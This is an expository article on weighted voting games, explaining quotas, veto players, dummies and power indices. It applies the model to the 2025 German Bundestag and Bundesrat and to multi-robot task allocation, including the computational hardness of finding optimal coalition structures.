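# Weighted voting games as models of legislatures and of resource allocation among cooperating agents

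## What a weighted voting game is and what it stands for

A weighted voting game is a mathematical model of group decisions in which some participants count for more than others. Each participant, or player, has a numerical weight, and a group of players wins if its weights add up to at least a fixed number, the quota. Political scientists use the model to study parliaments, where the players are parties, the weights are their seats and the quota is a majority. Computer scientists use it to study robots or software agents that pool resources such as time, money or battery power. In that case, the quota is the amount a task needs.

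The model belongs to cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics about players who can make binding agreements to work together. Its researchers study which groups will form and how the members will divide the gains.

### Definition and basic terms

The usual notation, which Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, also use, is [q; w1, ..., wn], with the quota first and then the weights of the n players. Any set of players is a coalition, whether or not its members have agreed to anything. If w(S) stands for the total weight of a coalition S, then the value of S is

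v(S) = 1 if w(S) ≥ q, and v(S) = 0 if w(S) < q.

A coalition with value 1 wins and a coalition with value 0 loses. A coalition wins even if its total weight only equals the quota. Weights cannot be negative, and the standard assumption is that all the players together reach the quota, since otherwise no coalition could win.

In the game [5; 3, 2, 1], players A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, and a coalition needs at least 5 to win. The only winning coalitions are A with B, who have exactly 5, and all three players, who have 6. A and C together have only 4, B and C have 3, and no player can win alone.

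The coalition of A and B is a minimal winning coalition, meaning that it wins but would lose if any one member left. The coalition of all three wins but is not minimal, because it would still win without C. A player is pivotal for a losing coalition if joining it makes it win. B is pivotal for the coalition containing only A, because B raises the total from 3 to 5. B is not pivotal for the coalition containing only C, which still loses with a total of 3, so a player is pivotal only relative to a particular coalition. Some authors use "critical" or "crucial" instead of "pivotal".

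C is a dummy because it is never pivotal, even though it holds a sixth of the total weight. A and B are veto players because each belongs to every winning coalition. A player has a veto if all the others together fall short of the quota. The others have 3 without A and 4 without B, so both A and B have a veto. Without C, the others have 5 and win, so C does not have one.

Whether a player is a dummy or has a veto depends on the quota as well as the weights. If the quota drops from 5 to 4 and the weights stay the same, A and C can win together, so C is no longer a dummy and B no longer has a veto.

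Because weights are never negative, adding players to a coalition can never turn a win into a loss. Game theorists call any game of wins and losses with this property a simple game. Sudhölter points out in *Star-shapedness of the kernel for homogeneous games* that the minimal winning coalitions determine such a game completely, since a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them. The game [5; 3, 2, 1] therefore amounts to the rule "A and B must both agree".

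Both *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) and *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) mention that some simple games cannot be represented by weights. Suppose that a job needs one of two matched pairs of tools, and that agents 1 and 2 hold one pair while agents 3 and 4 hold the other. If the game had weights, each of these pairs of agents would have to reach the quota q, so the four weights would total at least 2q. But agents 1 and 3 cannot do the job together, and neither can agents 2 and 4, so the same four weights would have to total less than 2q. No weights can meet both conditions, so this is not a weighted voting game. Weighted voting games cover only cases in which contributions add up on a single scale.

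### Two readings of the same numbers

*Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (Elkind and Pasechnik, 2008) describes weighted voting games as models of both political bodies and task allocation. In a political body, the players are parties, and a party's weight is the number of its supporters. In task allocation, the players are agents, an agent's weight measures what it can contribute, and the quota is how much of the resource the task requires.

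| Term | In a legislature | In a task |
|---|---|---|
| Player | A party | An agent, such as a robot or a program |
| Weight | The party's seats | The units of a resource that the agent can contribute |
| Quota | The seats needed to pass a law or elect a government | The units needed to complete the task, often called the threshold |
| Winning | Having enough votes to carry the decision | Having enough resources to finish the task |
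| Payoff | Ministries, budgets and influence on policy | The reward for the finished task |

Each column has its own assumptions. Treating a party with 49 seats as one player with weight 49 is accurate only if all 49 members vote the same way. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) accordingly describes a parliament as a weighted game "provided party discipline is absolute". A shareholders' meeting fits the model more easily because each owner casts all the votes attached to their shares. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund also fit more easily, since each member state has a block of votes. For tasks, a unit of the resource has to be worth the same whoever supplies it.

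The model also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a bill passes or a task gets done. Committees often choose among three or more options, and the result then depends on the counting method as well as the weights. With three voters and three options, *Weighted Committee Games* (2018) lists 51 structurally different committees under Borda's rule, which awards points by rank, and only 4 under Copeland's rule, which counts victories in head-to-head contests.

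The two columns differ most in the last row. A team that finishes a paid task has money, or something like it, to share only among its members. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, object that many votes, perhaps most, produce no such prize. A new law is a public good or a public bad that affects the parties that voted for it, those that voted against it and people who had no vote. The objection seems right for ordinary legislation, but it is weaker when parties bargain over a government, because the winners can divide ministries among themselves.

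### Weight is not power

A player's weight can be a poor measure of its influence. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a 100-seat parliament with two large parties of 49 seats each and a small party of 2. No party can govern alone, but any two have a majority. Each party is pivotal for exactly two coalitions, each made up of one other party alone. The small party therefore has as much influence over which coalitions win as either large party.

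The small party therefore has a strong bargaining position, and Bachrach and colleagues suggest that it could demand control of a far larger share of the budget than its 2% of the seats would seem to justify. They set the quota at 50 seats. Requiring more than half the seats would raise the quota to 51 but leave the game unchanged, because a large party and the small one hold 51 between them. At a quota of 52, those two parties fall one seat short, so the small party becomes a dummy and each large party has a veto.

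A player can also have a lot of weight and no influence. In the game [51; 26, 26, 26, 22], an example from the mathematics department at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the fourth player has 22 of the 100 votes but is a dummy. Any two of the larger players have 52 votes and don't need the fourth, while one larger player and the fourth have only 48. Aziz and colleagues observe that all players are equally powerful, whatever their weights, when the quota is so high that only the full set of players can win.

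Researchers measure these differences with a power index, a rule that gives each player a number according to how often that player is pivotal.

The gap between weight and power varies from game to game, and is sometimes very small. Felsenthal and Machover trace the worry about this gap back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787. Martin feared that if each state's representatives always voted as a bloc, the large states would have more power in the House of Representatives than even their numbers warranted. He was right that power need not be proportional to weight. But when Felsenthal and Machover applied a modern power index to the game he was concerned about, [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], they found each state's power almost exactly proportional to its weight.

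### Quotas above and below half

Legislatures and tasks differ in the size of their quotas. If the quota is more than half of the total weight, two coalitions with no member in common cannot both reach it, because together they would need more than the total weight. A legislature requires this, since otherwise one coalition could pass a law while another repealed it.

Five players with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 have a total weight of 9. With a quota of 5, only one coalition can win at a time, because the players outside it have a total weight of at most 4. With a quota of 4, two separate coalitions can win at once, since the player with weight 3 can join a player with weight 1 while the two players with weight 2 join each other. With a quota of 3, three can win at once, since the player with weight 3 wins alone and each player with weight 2 can join a different player with weight 1.

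A quota of exactly half is too low for a legislature. In a house of 100 seats with a quota of 50, both sides of a 50-50 split would win. The parliament whose parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats avoids this problem only because no coalition has exactly 50 seats.

The drawback of a high quota is that a coalition and everyone outside it may both lose. In [5; 3, 2, 1], if A and C vote one way and B votes the other, neither side reaches 5. In a parliament that requires a two-thirds majority, this happens whenever the larger side has more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, and the existing law then stays in place.

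When a weighted voting game models a task, the quota need not be more than half the total weight. A warehouse may have forty robots and need only four of them to lift a crate. In *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games* (2008), Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings pointed out that earlier research had tacitly assumed that all the players would form one coalition, perhaps because that research grew out of the study of governments. This assumption can be wasteful when agents have tasks to complete. In one of their examples, three agents have weights 1, 1 and 2, and the quota is 2. The agents complete only one task if all three work together, but two if the heavy agent works alone and the light agents form a pair. Elkind and colleagues therefore made the division of the players into separate coalitions, called a coalition structure, part of the game's outcome.

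Felsenthal and Machover are more critical of games in which separate coalitions can both win. They call such games "improper" and hold that they make no sense in cooperative game theory, except as components of larger games. Their disagreement with Elkind and colleagues depends on how many rewards there are. If there is only one, two winning coalitions cannot both have it, and the objection holds. Elkind and colleagues consider several tasks, each with its own reward, so two winning teams can collect two rewards. A low quota does not guarantee a reward for each winning team. In the setting that Bachrach and colleagues study, several teams may be capable of the task, but only the first to complete it is paid, so the teams compete for a single reward much as parties compete for office.

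Terminology partly follows this divide. In the study of the Greek Parliament, a "weighted majority game" is a weighted voting game whose quota is more than half the total weight. Sudhölter uses the same phrase for a weighted voting game with any quota.

### Origins

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced simple games in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. Their chapter on simple games covers winning, losing and minimal winning coalitions and uses majority games as examples. The word "dummy" appears earlier, in a discussion of four-player games. According to Sudhölter, they dealt only with the constant-sum case. In a simple game, this means that whenever a coalition loses, the players outside it win. Their theory therefore did not cover deadlock or tasks that two teams can complete at once. Damiani,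 in *Theory of Games and Formal Political Theory*, judges the analysis of coalitions to be the most distinctive part of the book, although economists of the time made more use of its treatment of utility and its mathematical tools.

Ten years later, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied simple games and weighted majority games to legislatures, including the United States Congress, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned people who design or reform voting systems that the mathematics of a system can hide a bias its designers neither intended nor noticed.

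In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a legislator's power by counting the combinations of votes in which that legislator could change the result. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that every citizen's vote should, as far as possible, be worth the same. One possible way to comply was to give legislators from larger districts more votes, a remedy Banzhaf criticised. According to Felsenthal and Machover, he at first rejected the Shapley–Shubik approach because it treated legislators as players out to maximise their winnings. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same idea as Banzhaf's in 1946, but few people had noticed.

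Computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems, in which many programs or robots interact, began studying the model seriously in about 2007, partly because it is compact. Describing a cooperative game in full means stating what every possible coalition can earn, and 50 players can form more than a thousand trillion coalitions, but a weighted voting game with 50 players needs only 51 numbers. In 2007 Elkind and three co-authors studied how hard it is for a computer to find stable ways of dividing the winnings in such games, and the following year Elkind and Pasechnik answered a question left open by that work.

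## Setting up the game for a legislature

To model a parliament as a weighted voting game, a researcher has to choose the players, their weights and the quota. Official records supply most of the numbers, but each choice also rests on an assumption about how the parliament works. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house, is a useful example because its recent votes challenge several of these assumptions. Its 630 members first met in March 2025. In May they elected Friedrich Merz as chancellor, at the head of a coalition between his Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD).

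### Players: parties or their members

Modelers usually treat each party as one player, which reduces the 630 members of the Bundestag to six players. This assumes that a party's members vote together, which German law does not require. Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, members are "not bound by orders or instructions" (English text from Legislationline).

On 6 May 2025, some members of the coalition backing Friedrich Merz for German chancellor did not vote for him. The coalition held 328 seats and Merz needed 316 votes, but the Bundestag's official minutes, *Amtliches Protokoll* (2025), record only 310 in favour, with 307 against and 3 abstentions. OSW's *Friedrich Merz elected Germany's Chancellor in the second round of voting* (2025) concludes that 18 coalition members withheld their support, and mentions discontent with the coalition deal and the cabinet appointments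 as the likely reason. That number is a minimum, because the ballot was secret and any opposition vote for Merz would have hidden another defection. Merz won a second ballot the same day with 325 votes.

A model with parties as players would have predicted a win in the first ballot. The Bundestag's *Wahl und Amtszeit der Bundeskanzler* (2026), a chapter of its data handbook, has the figures for every chancellor election since 1991.

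| Election | Votes needed | Coalition's seats | Votes in favour | Difference from seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Kohl | 332 | 398 | 378 | −20 |
| 1994, Kohl | 337 | 341 | 338 | −3 |
| 1998, Schröder | 335 | 345 | 351 | +6 |
| 2002, Schröder | 302 | 306 | 305 | −1 |
| 2005, Merkel | 308 | 448 | 397 | −51 |
| 2009, Merkel | 312 | 332 | 323 | −9 |
| 2013, Merkel | 316 | 503 | 462 | −41 |
| 2018, Merkel | 355 | 399 | 364 | −35 |
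| 2021, Scholz | 369 | 416 | 395 | −21 |
| 2025, Merz, first ballot | 316 | 328 | 310 | −18 |

Coalition members rarely, if ever, all voted for their candidate. The candidate got fewer votes than the coalition had seats in nine of the ten elections, and in 1998 Gerhard Schröder must have had at least six votes from outside his coalition. The shortfall was larger than Merz's in five earlier elections, but those candidates still won because their coalitions had more seats to spare. Angela Merkel could lose 44 votes in 2018 and still win, and she lost 35, whereas Merz could lose only 12 and lost 18. The model therefore predicted nine of the ten results correctly, although its assumption of perfect discipline was nearly always false. It is least reliable for coalitions with a narrow majority.

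Secret ballots are a hard test of party discipline because parties cannot punish defectors they cannot identify. Open votes may give parties more control, but even then members do not always vote together. In *Coalition Structure and Polarization in Parliamentary Voting Networks*, Collu, Scala and La Nave (2026) studied public votes in the Italian parliament between 2018 and 2021, when three governments held office in turn. They gave each parliamentary group a coherence score, which is 1 if all its members vote identically and falls as their votes diverge. The Five Star Movement belonged to all three governments. Among its senators, the score for the first 50 days of each government was 0.97 under the first, 0.93 under the second and 0.85 under the third.

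These scores probably exaggerate rebellion. The method treats absence as abstention, and counts either as half a disagreement with a member who votes yes or no. A group whose members never contradicted one another would still score about 0.85 if a random 18% of them missed each vote.

Collu and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort members into blocs by how often they voted alike. On paper, the second government had 343 supporters and 269 opponents in the lower house, but the algorithm found a government bloc of 301 and an opposition bloc of 311. The opposition bloc included 15% of the Five Star members and 7% of the Democratic Party's members, all of whom were nominally on the government's side. These figures suggest that a coalition agreement is poor evidence of how every member will vote. They do not mean that the government was losing votes, because the split between the blocs was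 weak.

Members can also leave their party, which changes the weights between elections but not necessarily the game. *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* examines Ecuador's National Assembly in the second half of 2021, when members moved between groups but the minimal winning coalitions stayed the same. In the Bundestag, the coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD would stop winning if 13 of its members left to sit as independents.

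Even what counts as one party can matter. The CDU and the CSU, its Bavarian sister, are separate parties with 164 and 44 seats, but they form a single group in the Bundestag, and most descriptions of the parliament list them together. Treating them as separate players would make new winning coalitions possible. The CDU and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) have exactly 316 seats without the CSU, and so do the AfD, the SPD and the CSU without the CDU.

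A researcher can also treat a whole alliance as one player. *Voting power of political parties in the Senate of Chile* (2018) analyses the Chilean Senate both by party and with only three players: the two large alliances and the parties outside them. The three-player version is easier to analyse, but it assumes that all members of an alliance vote together.

### Weights: seats, not votes

An electoral rule converts a party's votes into seats. The final result in the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the following weights, with the CDU and CSU combined.

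| Party | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 28.6% | 208 | 33.0% |
| AfD | 20.8% | 152 | 24.1% |
| SPD | 16.4% | 120 | 19.0% |
| Greens | 11.6% | 85 | 13.5% |
| The Left | 8.8% | 64 | 10.2% |
| SSW | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Others | 13.7% | 0 | 0% |

Every party except the tiny SSW has a larger share of seats than of votes, because parties with less than 5% of the vote normally get no seats. The SSW is exempt from this threshold because it represents the Danish and Frisian minorities. The CDU/CSU and SPD together won 45.0% of the vote and 52.1% of the seats. If the weights were vote shares and the quota were half of all votes, no two parties could win together, since the largest pair, the CDU/CSU and AfD, would have 49.4%.

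The 5% threshold determined which coalitions could win. The BSW, a party that had broken away from the Left, received 4.981% of the vote. If it had reached 5%, a proportional division of the 630 seats would have given it about 34. The CDU/CSU and SPD would have had about 310 together, about six short of a majority. A tiny change in the votes would have removed the present government from the list of winning coalitions, while the small changes in Ecuador left the list as it was. The weights therefore need to be more precise when coalitions are close to the quota.

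In some chambers, lawmakers fix the weights directly. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, represents the governments of the 16 federal states. According to the Bundesrat's *Distribution of votes*, each state has three to six votes, depending on its population, and the total is 69. The chamber describes the scale as a compromise between treating the states equally and representing people equally. Treaties fix the weights for some international bodies, and negotiators can choose them with the distribution of power in mind.

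The states in the Bundesrat also fit the idea of a player better than the parties in the Bundestag do. Article 51 of the Basic Law requires each state to cast its votes as a block. A state election can change who casts the state's votes, but not how many it has.

### Quota: a majority of what?

A parliament may use different quotas for different decisions. The Basic Law requires a majority of the members of the Bundestag to elect a chancellor. Article 121 defines this majority by the legal number of members, so the quota is 316 regardless of attendance. Changing the constitution requires two-thirds of the members, or 420. Ordinary laws need only a majority of the votes cast, so the number required varies with turnout and abstentions.

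With the quota at 316, a coalition that includes the CDU/CSU needs 108 more seats. Either the AfD or the SPD can supply them alone, while the Greens and the Left can do so only together. The parties other than the CDU/CSU have 422 seats, so a winning coalition among them can leave out at most 106. It can do without the Greens or without the Left, but not without both, and it cannot do without the AfD or the SPD. This gives five minimal winning coalitions:

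| Minimal winning coalition at 316 | Seats |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, AfD | 360 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD | 328 |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, Left | 357 |
| AfD, SPD, Greens | 357 |
| AfD, SPD, Left | 336 |

The SSW is a dummy because no coalition of other parties has exactly 315 seats. The AfD and SPD have the same opportunities to form winning coalitions, although the AfD has 32 more seats. The Greens and the Left also have the same opportunities as each other. If the SSW is left out, the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions as the legislature, and its weights are the smallest whole numbers that produce them.

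Three of the five coalitions include the AfD. The other parties refuse to work with it, which the basic model does not account for. The CDU/CSU and SPD formed the only winning pair without the AfD, and the Bundestag's *Union und SPD* (2026) still describes them as the coalition groups in November 2026.

Raising the quota to 420 changes more than the size of the coalitions. A coalition now wins if it leaves out no more than 210 seats, and the minimal ones are these:

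| Minimal winning coalition at 420 | Seats |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, AfD, SPD | 480 |
| CDU/CSU, AfD, Greens | 445 |
| CDU/CSU, AfD, Left | 424 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens, Left | 477 |
| AfD, SPD, Greens, Left | 421 |

The AfD is now interchangeable with the CDU/CSU, and the SPD with the Greens and the Left. The SPD has 56 more seats than the Left, which made it a much more useful partner at a quota of 316 but gives it no advantage at 420. The SSW is still a dummy. The CDU/CSU has 208 seats and would need 211 for a veto. The other four large parties can reach the quota without it, with one seat to spare.

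The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Coalition, Opposition, Extinction* points out that, without the AfD, the CDU/CSU can change the constitution only with the support of all three of the SPD, the Greens and the Left. On 6 May 2025, Merz's coalition had enough seats to elect a chancellor by itself, but it also needed opposition votes to hold the second ballot that day, because waiving the notice period required two-thirds of the members present. The CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left proposed the waiver together.

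A parliament therefore has no single distribution of power. In the Chilean study, one of the two alliances sometimes had all the power in the Senate under some quotas, but for constitutional laws the alliances had equal power under every president.

### Abstention

Abstaining has the same effect as voting no when a vote needs 316 members in favour, but not when it needs only a majority of those voting. In his failed first ballot, Merz had three more votes in favour than against, which would have been enough to pass an ordinary bill.

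In the vote on the 2025 budget, the quota fell because 38 members did not vote. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2025) records 324 votes for the budget and 268 against, with no abstentions, so 297 votes would have been enough to pass it.

Abstention became a bargaining tool in December 2025, when 18 young members of the CDU/CSU rebelled against a pensions bill. If they and the whole opposition had voted no, the bill would have failed by 310 to 320. The Left then announced that its 64 members would abstain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The green light from the Budestag* explains that their abstention would have lowered the majority required and made the rebels' votes unnecessary. With the Left abstaining, the bill would have passed by 310 to 256 even if the rebels had voted no. It would also have passed, by 310 to 302, if the Left had voted no and the rebels had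 abstained.

The bill passed by 318 to 224 with 53 abstentions, Newsday (2025) reported. The Left did abstain, according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, but the bill would have passed without its help. The government also reached the 316 votes that Merz had wanted for political reasons, although the law did not require them.

A researcher can keep the standard model by fixing who abstains and adjusting the quota. If the Left abstains and everyone else votes, 566 votes remain and 284 are enough to pass a law. The Left's abstention therefore lets the CDU/CSU and Greens, who have 293 votes together, pass a law that they could not pass if the Left voted no.

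The alternative is to make abstention a third option for every player. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) does this for voters with one vote each, in a game where a motion passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. A voter can then change the result in two situations. If the others are tied, the motion passes only if the voter votes yes. If yes is one vote ahead among the others, the motion fails only if the voter votes no. Allowing abstention is more realistic, but a list of winning coalitions no longer describes the game, because the result depends on who votes no as well as who votes yes. The paper also assumes that all combinations of yes, no and abstention are equally likely, which describes the Left's offer poorly.

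### Minority governments

The parties in a government need not form a winning coalition. If no candidate for chancellor gets 316 votes within 14 days of a failed first ballot, Article 63 requires another ballot, which the candidate with the most votes wins. If the winner lacks a majority of the members, the federal president either appoints the winner or dissolves the Bundestag.

This last ballot is not a weighted voting game because it has no fixed quota. The number of votes needed to win depends on what the other parties do. The CDU/CSU would win with its 208 votes if every party backed its own candidate, but it would lose if the SPD, Greens and Left united their 269 votes behind one person.

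A minority chancellor is hard to remove. Under Article 67, the Bundestag can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members. In the current Bundestag, every winning coalition without the CDU/CSU contains both the AfD and the SPD. A chancellor with only the CDU/CSU's support could therefore stay in office as long as those two parties failed to agree on a replacement.

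Such a government would still have to find votes for its laws. *On the efficiency of the new Italian Senate* (2013), which simulates the newly elected Senate, includes a similar scenario in which there are no standing alliances after an initial vote of confidence, and a different majority can form for each law. The weighted voting game suits this situation well if the researcher applies it to each bill rather than treating the cabinet as the winning coalition. Abstention matters even more here. The CDU/CSU could pass a law alone, by 208 to 150, if the AfD and SPD both abstained.

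### A second chamber

Many laws also need the approval of another chamber. *With a little help from my friends* (2022) models the Italian parliament, where parties sit in both houses, and counts a coalition as winning only if it has a majority in each. Every party therefore has two weights, one for each house, and a coalition has to meet both quotas.

The two tests cannot always be merged into one. Suppose three equal parties, A, B and C, sit in the lower house and three equal states, X, Y and Z, sit in the upper house, and a law needs two votes in each. The coalitions {A, B, X, Y} and {A, C, X, Z} win, while {A, B, C, X} fails in the upper house and {A, X, Y, Z} fails in the lower house. Each pair of coalitions contains A and X twice and everyone else once, so any single set of weights would give the two pairs the same total. As with the matched pairs of tools, that total would have to be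 at least twice the quota, because the first two coalitions win, and less than twice the quota, because the other two lose, which is impossible.

Germany has this structure for laws that need the Bundesrat's consent. The players are parties in the Bundestag, the lower house, and state governments in the Bundesrat, the upper house. The state governments are often coalitions themselves. An ordinary decision in the Bundesrat needs 35 of its 69 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. A constitutional amendment needs 46 votes in the Bundesrat and 420 in the Bundestag.

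For other laws the Bundesrat can only object, and the quota in the Bundestag depends on the size of the Bundesrat's vote to object. If the Bundesrat objects by a simple majority, 316 members of the Bundestag can override it, so the 318 votes for the pensions bill would have been two more than needed. If at least two-thirds of the Bundesrat objects, an override requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including at least 316 members. The governing coalition's 328 votes would then be enough only if no more than 164 members voted against.

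## Setting up the game for tasks that need pooled resources

Someone who models a team of robots or programs as a weighted voting game has to decide which resource matters, how much of it each agent can give and how much the task needs, because no constitution or electoral office supplies these numbers. Choosing the players is easier than in a parliament, because a robot, unlike a party, has no members who might disagree.

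### Weights, quota and value

Suppose five robots have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours of battery life left, and clearing a road takes 5 robot-hours. The weights are the hours, the quota is 5 and the finished job is worth 1. This is the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], which also describes the Bundestag when it elects a chancellor. The 3-hour robot corresponds to the CDU/CSU, the 2-hour robots to the AfD and the SPD, and the 1-hour robots to the Greens and the Left.

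Sometimes the modeler has to construct the weights. In *Multi-agent Coalition Formation for Distributed Area Coverage*, Cheng and Dasgupta (2011) calculated weights for robots that sweep unknown ground, as in search and rescue or mine clearance, from each robot's ability to cover an area. While a party usually keeps its seats until the next election, a robot's weight can change during the job as its battery runs down. The game therefore describes the robots only at one moment.

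In a weighted voting game, the weights measure a single resource, but some tasks need more than one. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes a firefighting task in which some robots detect fires and others carry water. The water carriers cannot do this job without a detector, however much water they hold. The team therefore has to meet two quotas, one for detection and one for water, much as some laws have to pass two chambers.

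Amounts of the resource also have to add up, so that five robots with one hour each can replace one robot with five hours. This is reasonable for money, or for computing time on a job that divides into independent parts, but less so for moving a heavy load, where the robots must push in the right direction at the right moment.

The model leaves out the difficulty of coordinating. Karam and colleagues imagine a warehouse of identical robots in which a small package needs one robot, a medium package two and a large package three. Each robot has a weight of 1, so the quotas are 1, 2 and 3. If the robots choose packages without telling each other, several may go to the same small package while the large one stays where it is. Three robots still count as a winning coalition for the large package, because winning depends on whether a team could move the package, not on whether the team will form.

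In a weighted voting game, adding an agent never makes a winning group lose, although a crowded team may work badly in practice. *The near exact bin covering problem* (Levin, 2022) studies a version with a ceiling as well as a quota, so a group succeeds only if its total lies between the two. Levin's example is food containers, which have a minimum weight but cannot be overfilled. The same rule would suit a work site with limited space. The resulting game is not a simple game, because adding a player can turn a win into a loss.

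Finally, the model gives no partial credit. A team with 4 of the 5 required robot-hours earns nothing, and a team with 9 earns no more than a team with 5. This suits a task like lifting a crate, which the robots either manage or don't, but not one like mowing a lawn, where partly finished work has some value.

### Several teams at once

Because a surplus earns nothing, the grand coalition, which contains all the players, is often wasteful when the quota is low. In the model that Elkind and colleagues proposed in 2008, an outcome therefore consists of a coalition structure and a division of the rewards. Each winning team has 1 to share among its own members, each losing team has 0, and teams do not pay each other. The value of a coalition structure CS is the sum of the values of its teams,

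v(CS) = Σ v(C), summed over all teams C in CS,

which is simply the number of tasks that the agents complete. It can never exceed the agents' total weight divided by the quota, rounded down.

If six agents have 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 units of a resource and each task needs 6 units, the agents can complete at most three tasks because they have 18 units in total.

| Teams | Units in each team | Tasks completed |
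|---|---|---|
| All six together | 18 | 1 |
| 5+4, 3+3, 2+1 | 9, 6, 3 | 2 |
| 5+1, 4+2, 3+3 | 6, 6, 6 | 3 |

The grand coalition wastes 12 units. The second division wastes 6, because the first team has 3 more than it needs and the last team has only 3, too few to complete a task. The third division wastes nothing and is the only one of the 203 possible divisions that completes three tasks. Completing three tasks uses every unit, so the agent with 5 must join the agent with 1, and the agent with 4 must then join the agent with 2.

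If any one of the six agents breaks down, the others can complete only two tasks, so losing the agent with 1 unit does as much damage as losing the agent with 5. A small error in measuring the weights can have the same effect. If the largest agent really has 4.9 units, its team fails.

Elkind and colleagues point out two ways to simplify the search for a good division. Agents in losing teams can all go into one leftover group, since merging those teams loses nothing. Winning teams can release every member they do not need, and the released agents may then be able to complete another task.

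### Why the best division is hard to find

Checking every division into teams is feasible for six agents but not for fifty, who can be divided in more than 10^47 ways. Better methods exist, but Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

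The argument starts from Partition, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes an agent's weight, and the quota is half the total. The agents can complete two tasks only if they split into two teams that each have exactly half the total weight, so determining whether they can complete two tasks solves Partition.

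Partition becomes easy when the numbers are small, because a computer can list every sum they can make. The task problem remains hard even then. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) shows this using the related problem of splitting a list of numbers into many groups of three with the same sum. The difficulty comes from fitting many teams together as well as from the size of the numbers.

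Researchers in operations research have long known the same problem as bin covering. The agents are items with sizes, the teams are bins, and the aim is to fill as many bins as possible to at least a fixed level. *Bin Completion Algorithms for Multicontainer Packing, Knapsack, and Covering Problems* (2011) lists applications that include packing peach slices into cans that must each contain the advertised weight, and breaking up a monopoly into companies large enough to survive. It also states the problem as an integer program, a form that standard software can work on. Let x_ij be 1 if agent i works on task j and 0 otherwise, and let y_j be 1 if task j counts as completed and 0 otherwise. The program is then to

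maximise Σ_j y_j

subject to Σ_i w_i x_ij ≥ q y_j for every task j, and Σ_j x_ij ≤ 1 for every agent i.

The first condition says that a completed task must have enough resources, and the second that no agent can work on two tasks.

A simple method always completes at least half of the maximum number of tasks. It goes through the agents in any order, adds them to a team until the team reaches the quota q, and then starts the next team. An agent that can complete a task alone counts as having exactly q units, since any more would be surplus. With the six agents ordered from largest to smallest, the method forms the teams 5+4 and 3+3, and the remaining 2+1 falls short of the quota, so it completes two tasks out of a possible three.

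The method always completes at least half as many tasks as the best possible division. Suppose it completes m tasks. Each winning team had less than q before its last member joined, and that member added at most q, so the team has less than 2q. The leftover agents have less than q. All the agents together therefore have less than (2m + 1)q, so no division can complete more than 2m tasks.

Aziz and de Keijzer prove that no fast method can guarantee more than half the maximum number of tasks, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions. In the Partition example the maximum is either one task or two, so a method that always did better than half would have to find a second task whenever one was possible. Aziz and de Keijzer present their approximation results as the first for this problem, but Cao and Yang's *Selfish Bin Covering* (2009) had already traced both the guarantee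 of one half and the limit on improving it to earlier work on bin covering by Assmann and colleagues.

The limit comes from cases in which very few tasks are possible, so missing one means missing half. When many tasks are possible, according to Levin, other algorithms can come as close to the maximum as the user likes, and their running time grows only moderately as the user asks for more precision. The simple method does not improve in this way. But no method can guarantee more than half the maximum if it must assign each agent on arrival, without knowing who will come next.

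### Agents of only a few kinds

Computing an exact answer is also feasible when the agents have only a few different weights. Agents with the same weight are interchangeable, so an algorithm has to track only how many agents of each weight are still available. Aziz and de Keijzer use this to build the answer from smaller groups of agents.

Suppose that a fleet has 25 robots with 4 units each and 25 with 3 units, and that a task needs 10. Let f(a, b) be the largest number of tasks that a robots of the first kind and b of the second can complete. If the first team takes c and d robots of the two kinds, the rest can complete f(a − c, b − d) tasks. The computer tries every possible first team and keeps the best result:

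f(a, b) = max [v(c, d) + f(a − c, b − d)],

where v(c, d) is 1 if 4c + 3d is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. It starts with the smallest groups and stores each result, which takes a table of only 26 × 26 = 676 entries. The answer for the whole fleet is 16 tasks. Twelve teams have one robot of the first kind and two of the second, and four teams have three robots of the first kind. No division can do better, because every team needs at least three robots.

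The table grows quickly with the number of kinds. With five robots of each of ten kinds, it would have 6^10 entries, or about 60 million, and each entry would require a search through many possible teams. With k kinds among n agents, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(2k), which is manageable only if k is small. Aziz and de Keijzer argue that k is often small in practice, since a rescue operation may have many workers but only a few types, such as firefighters, police officers and medics.

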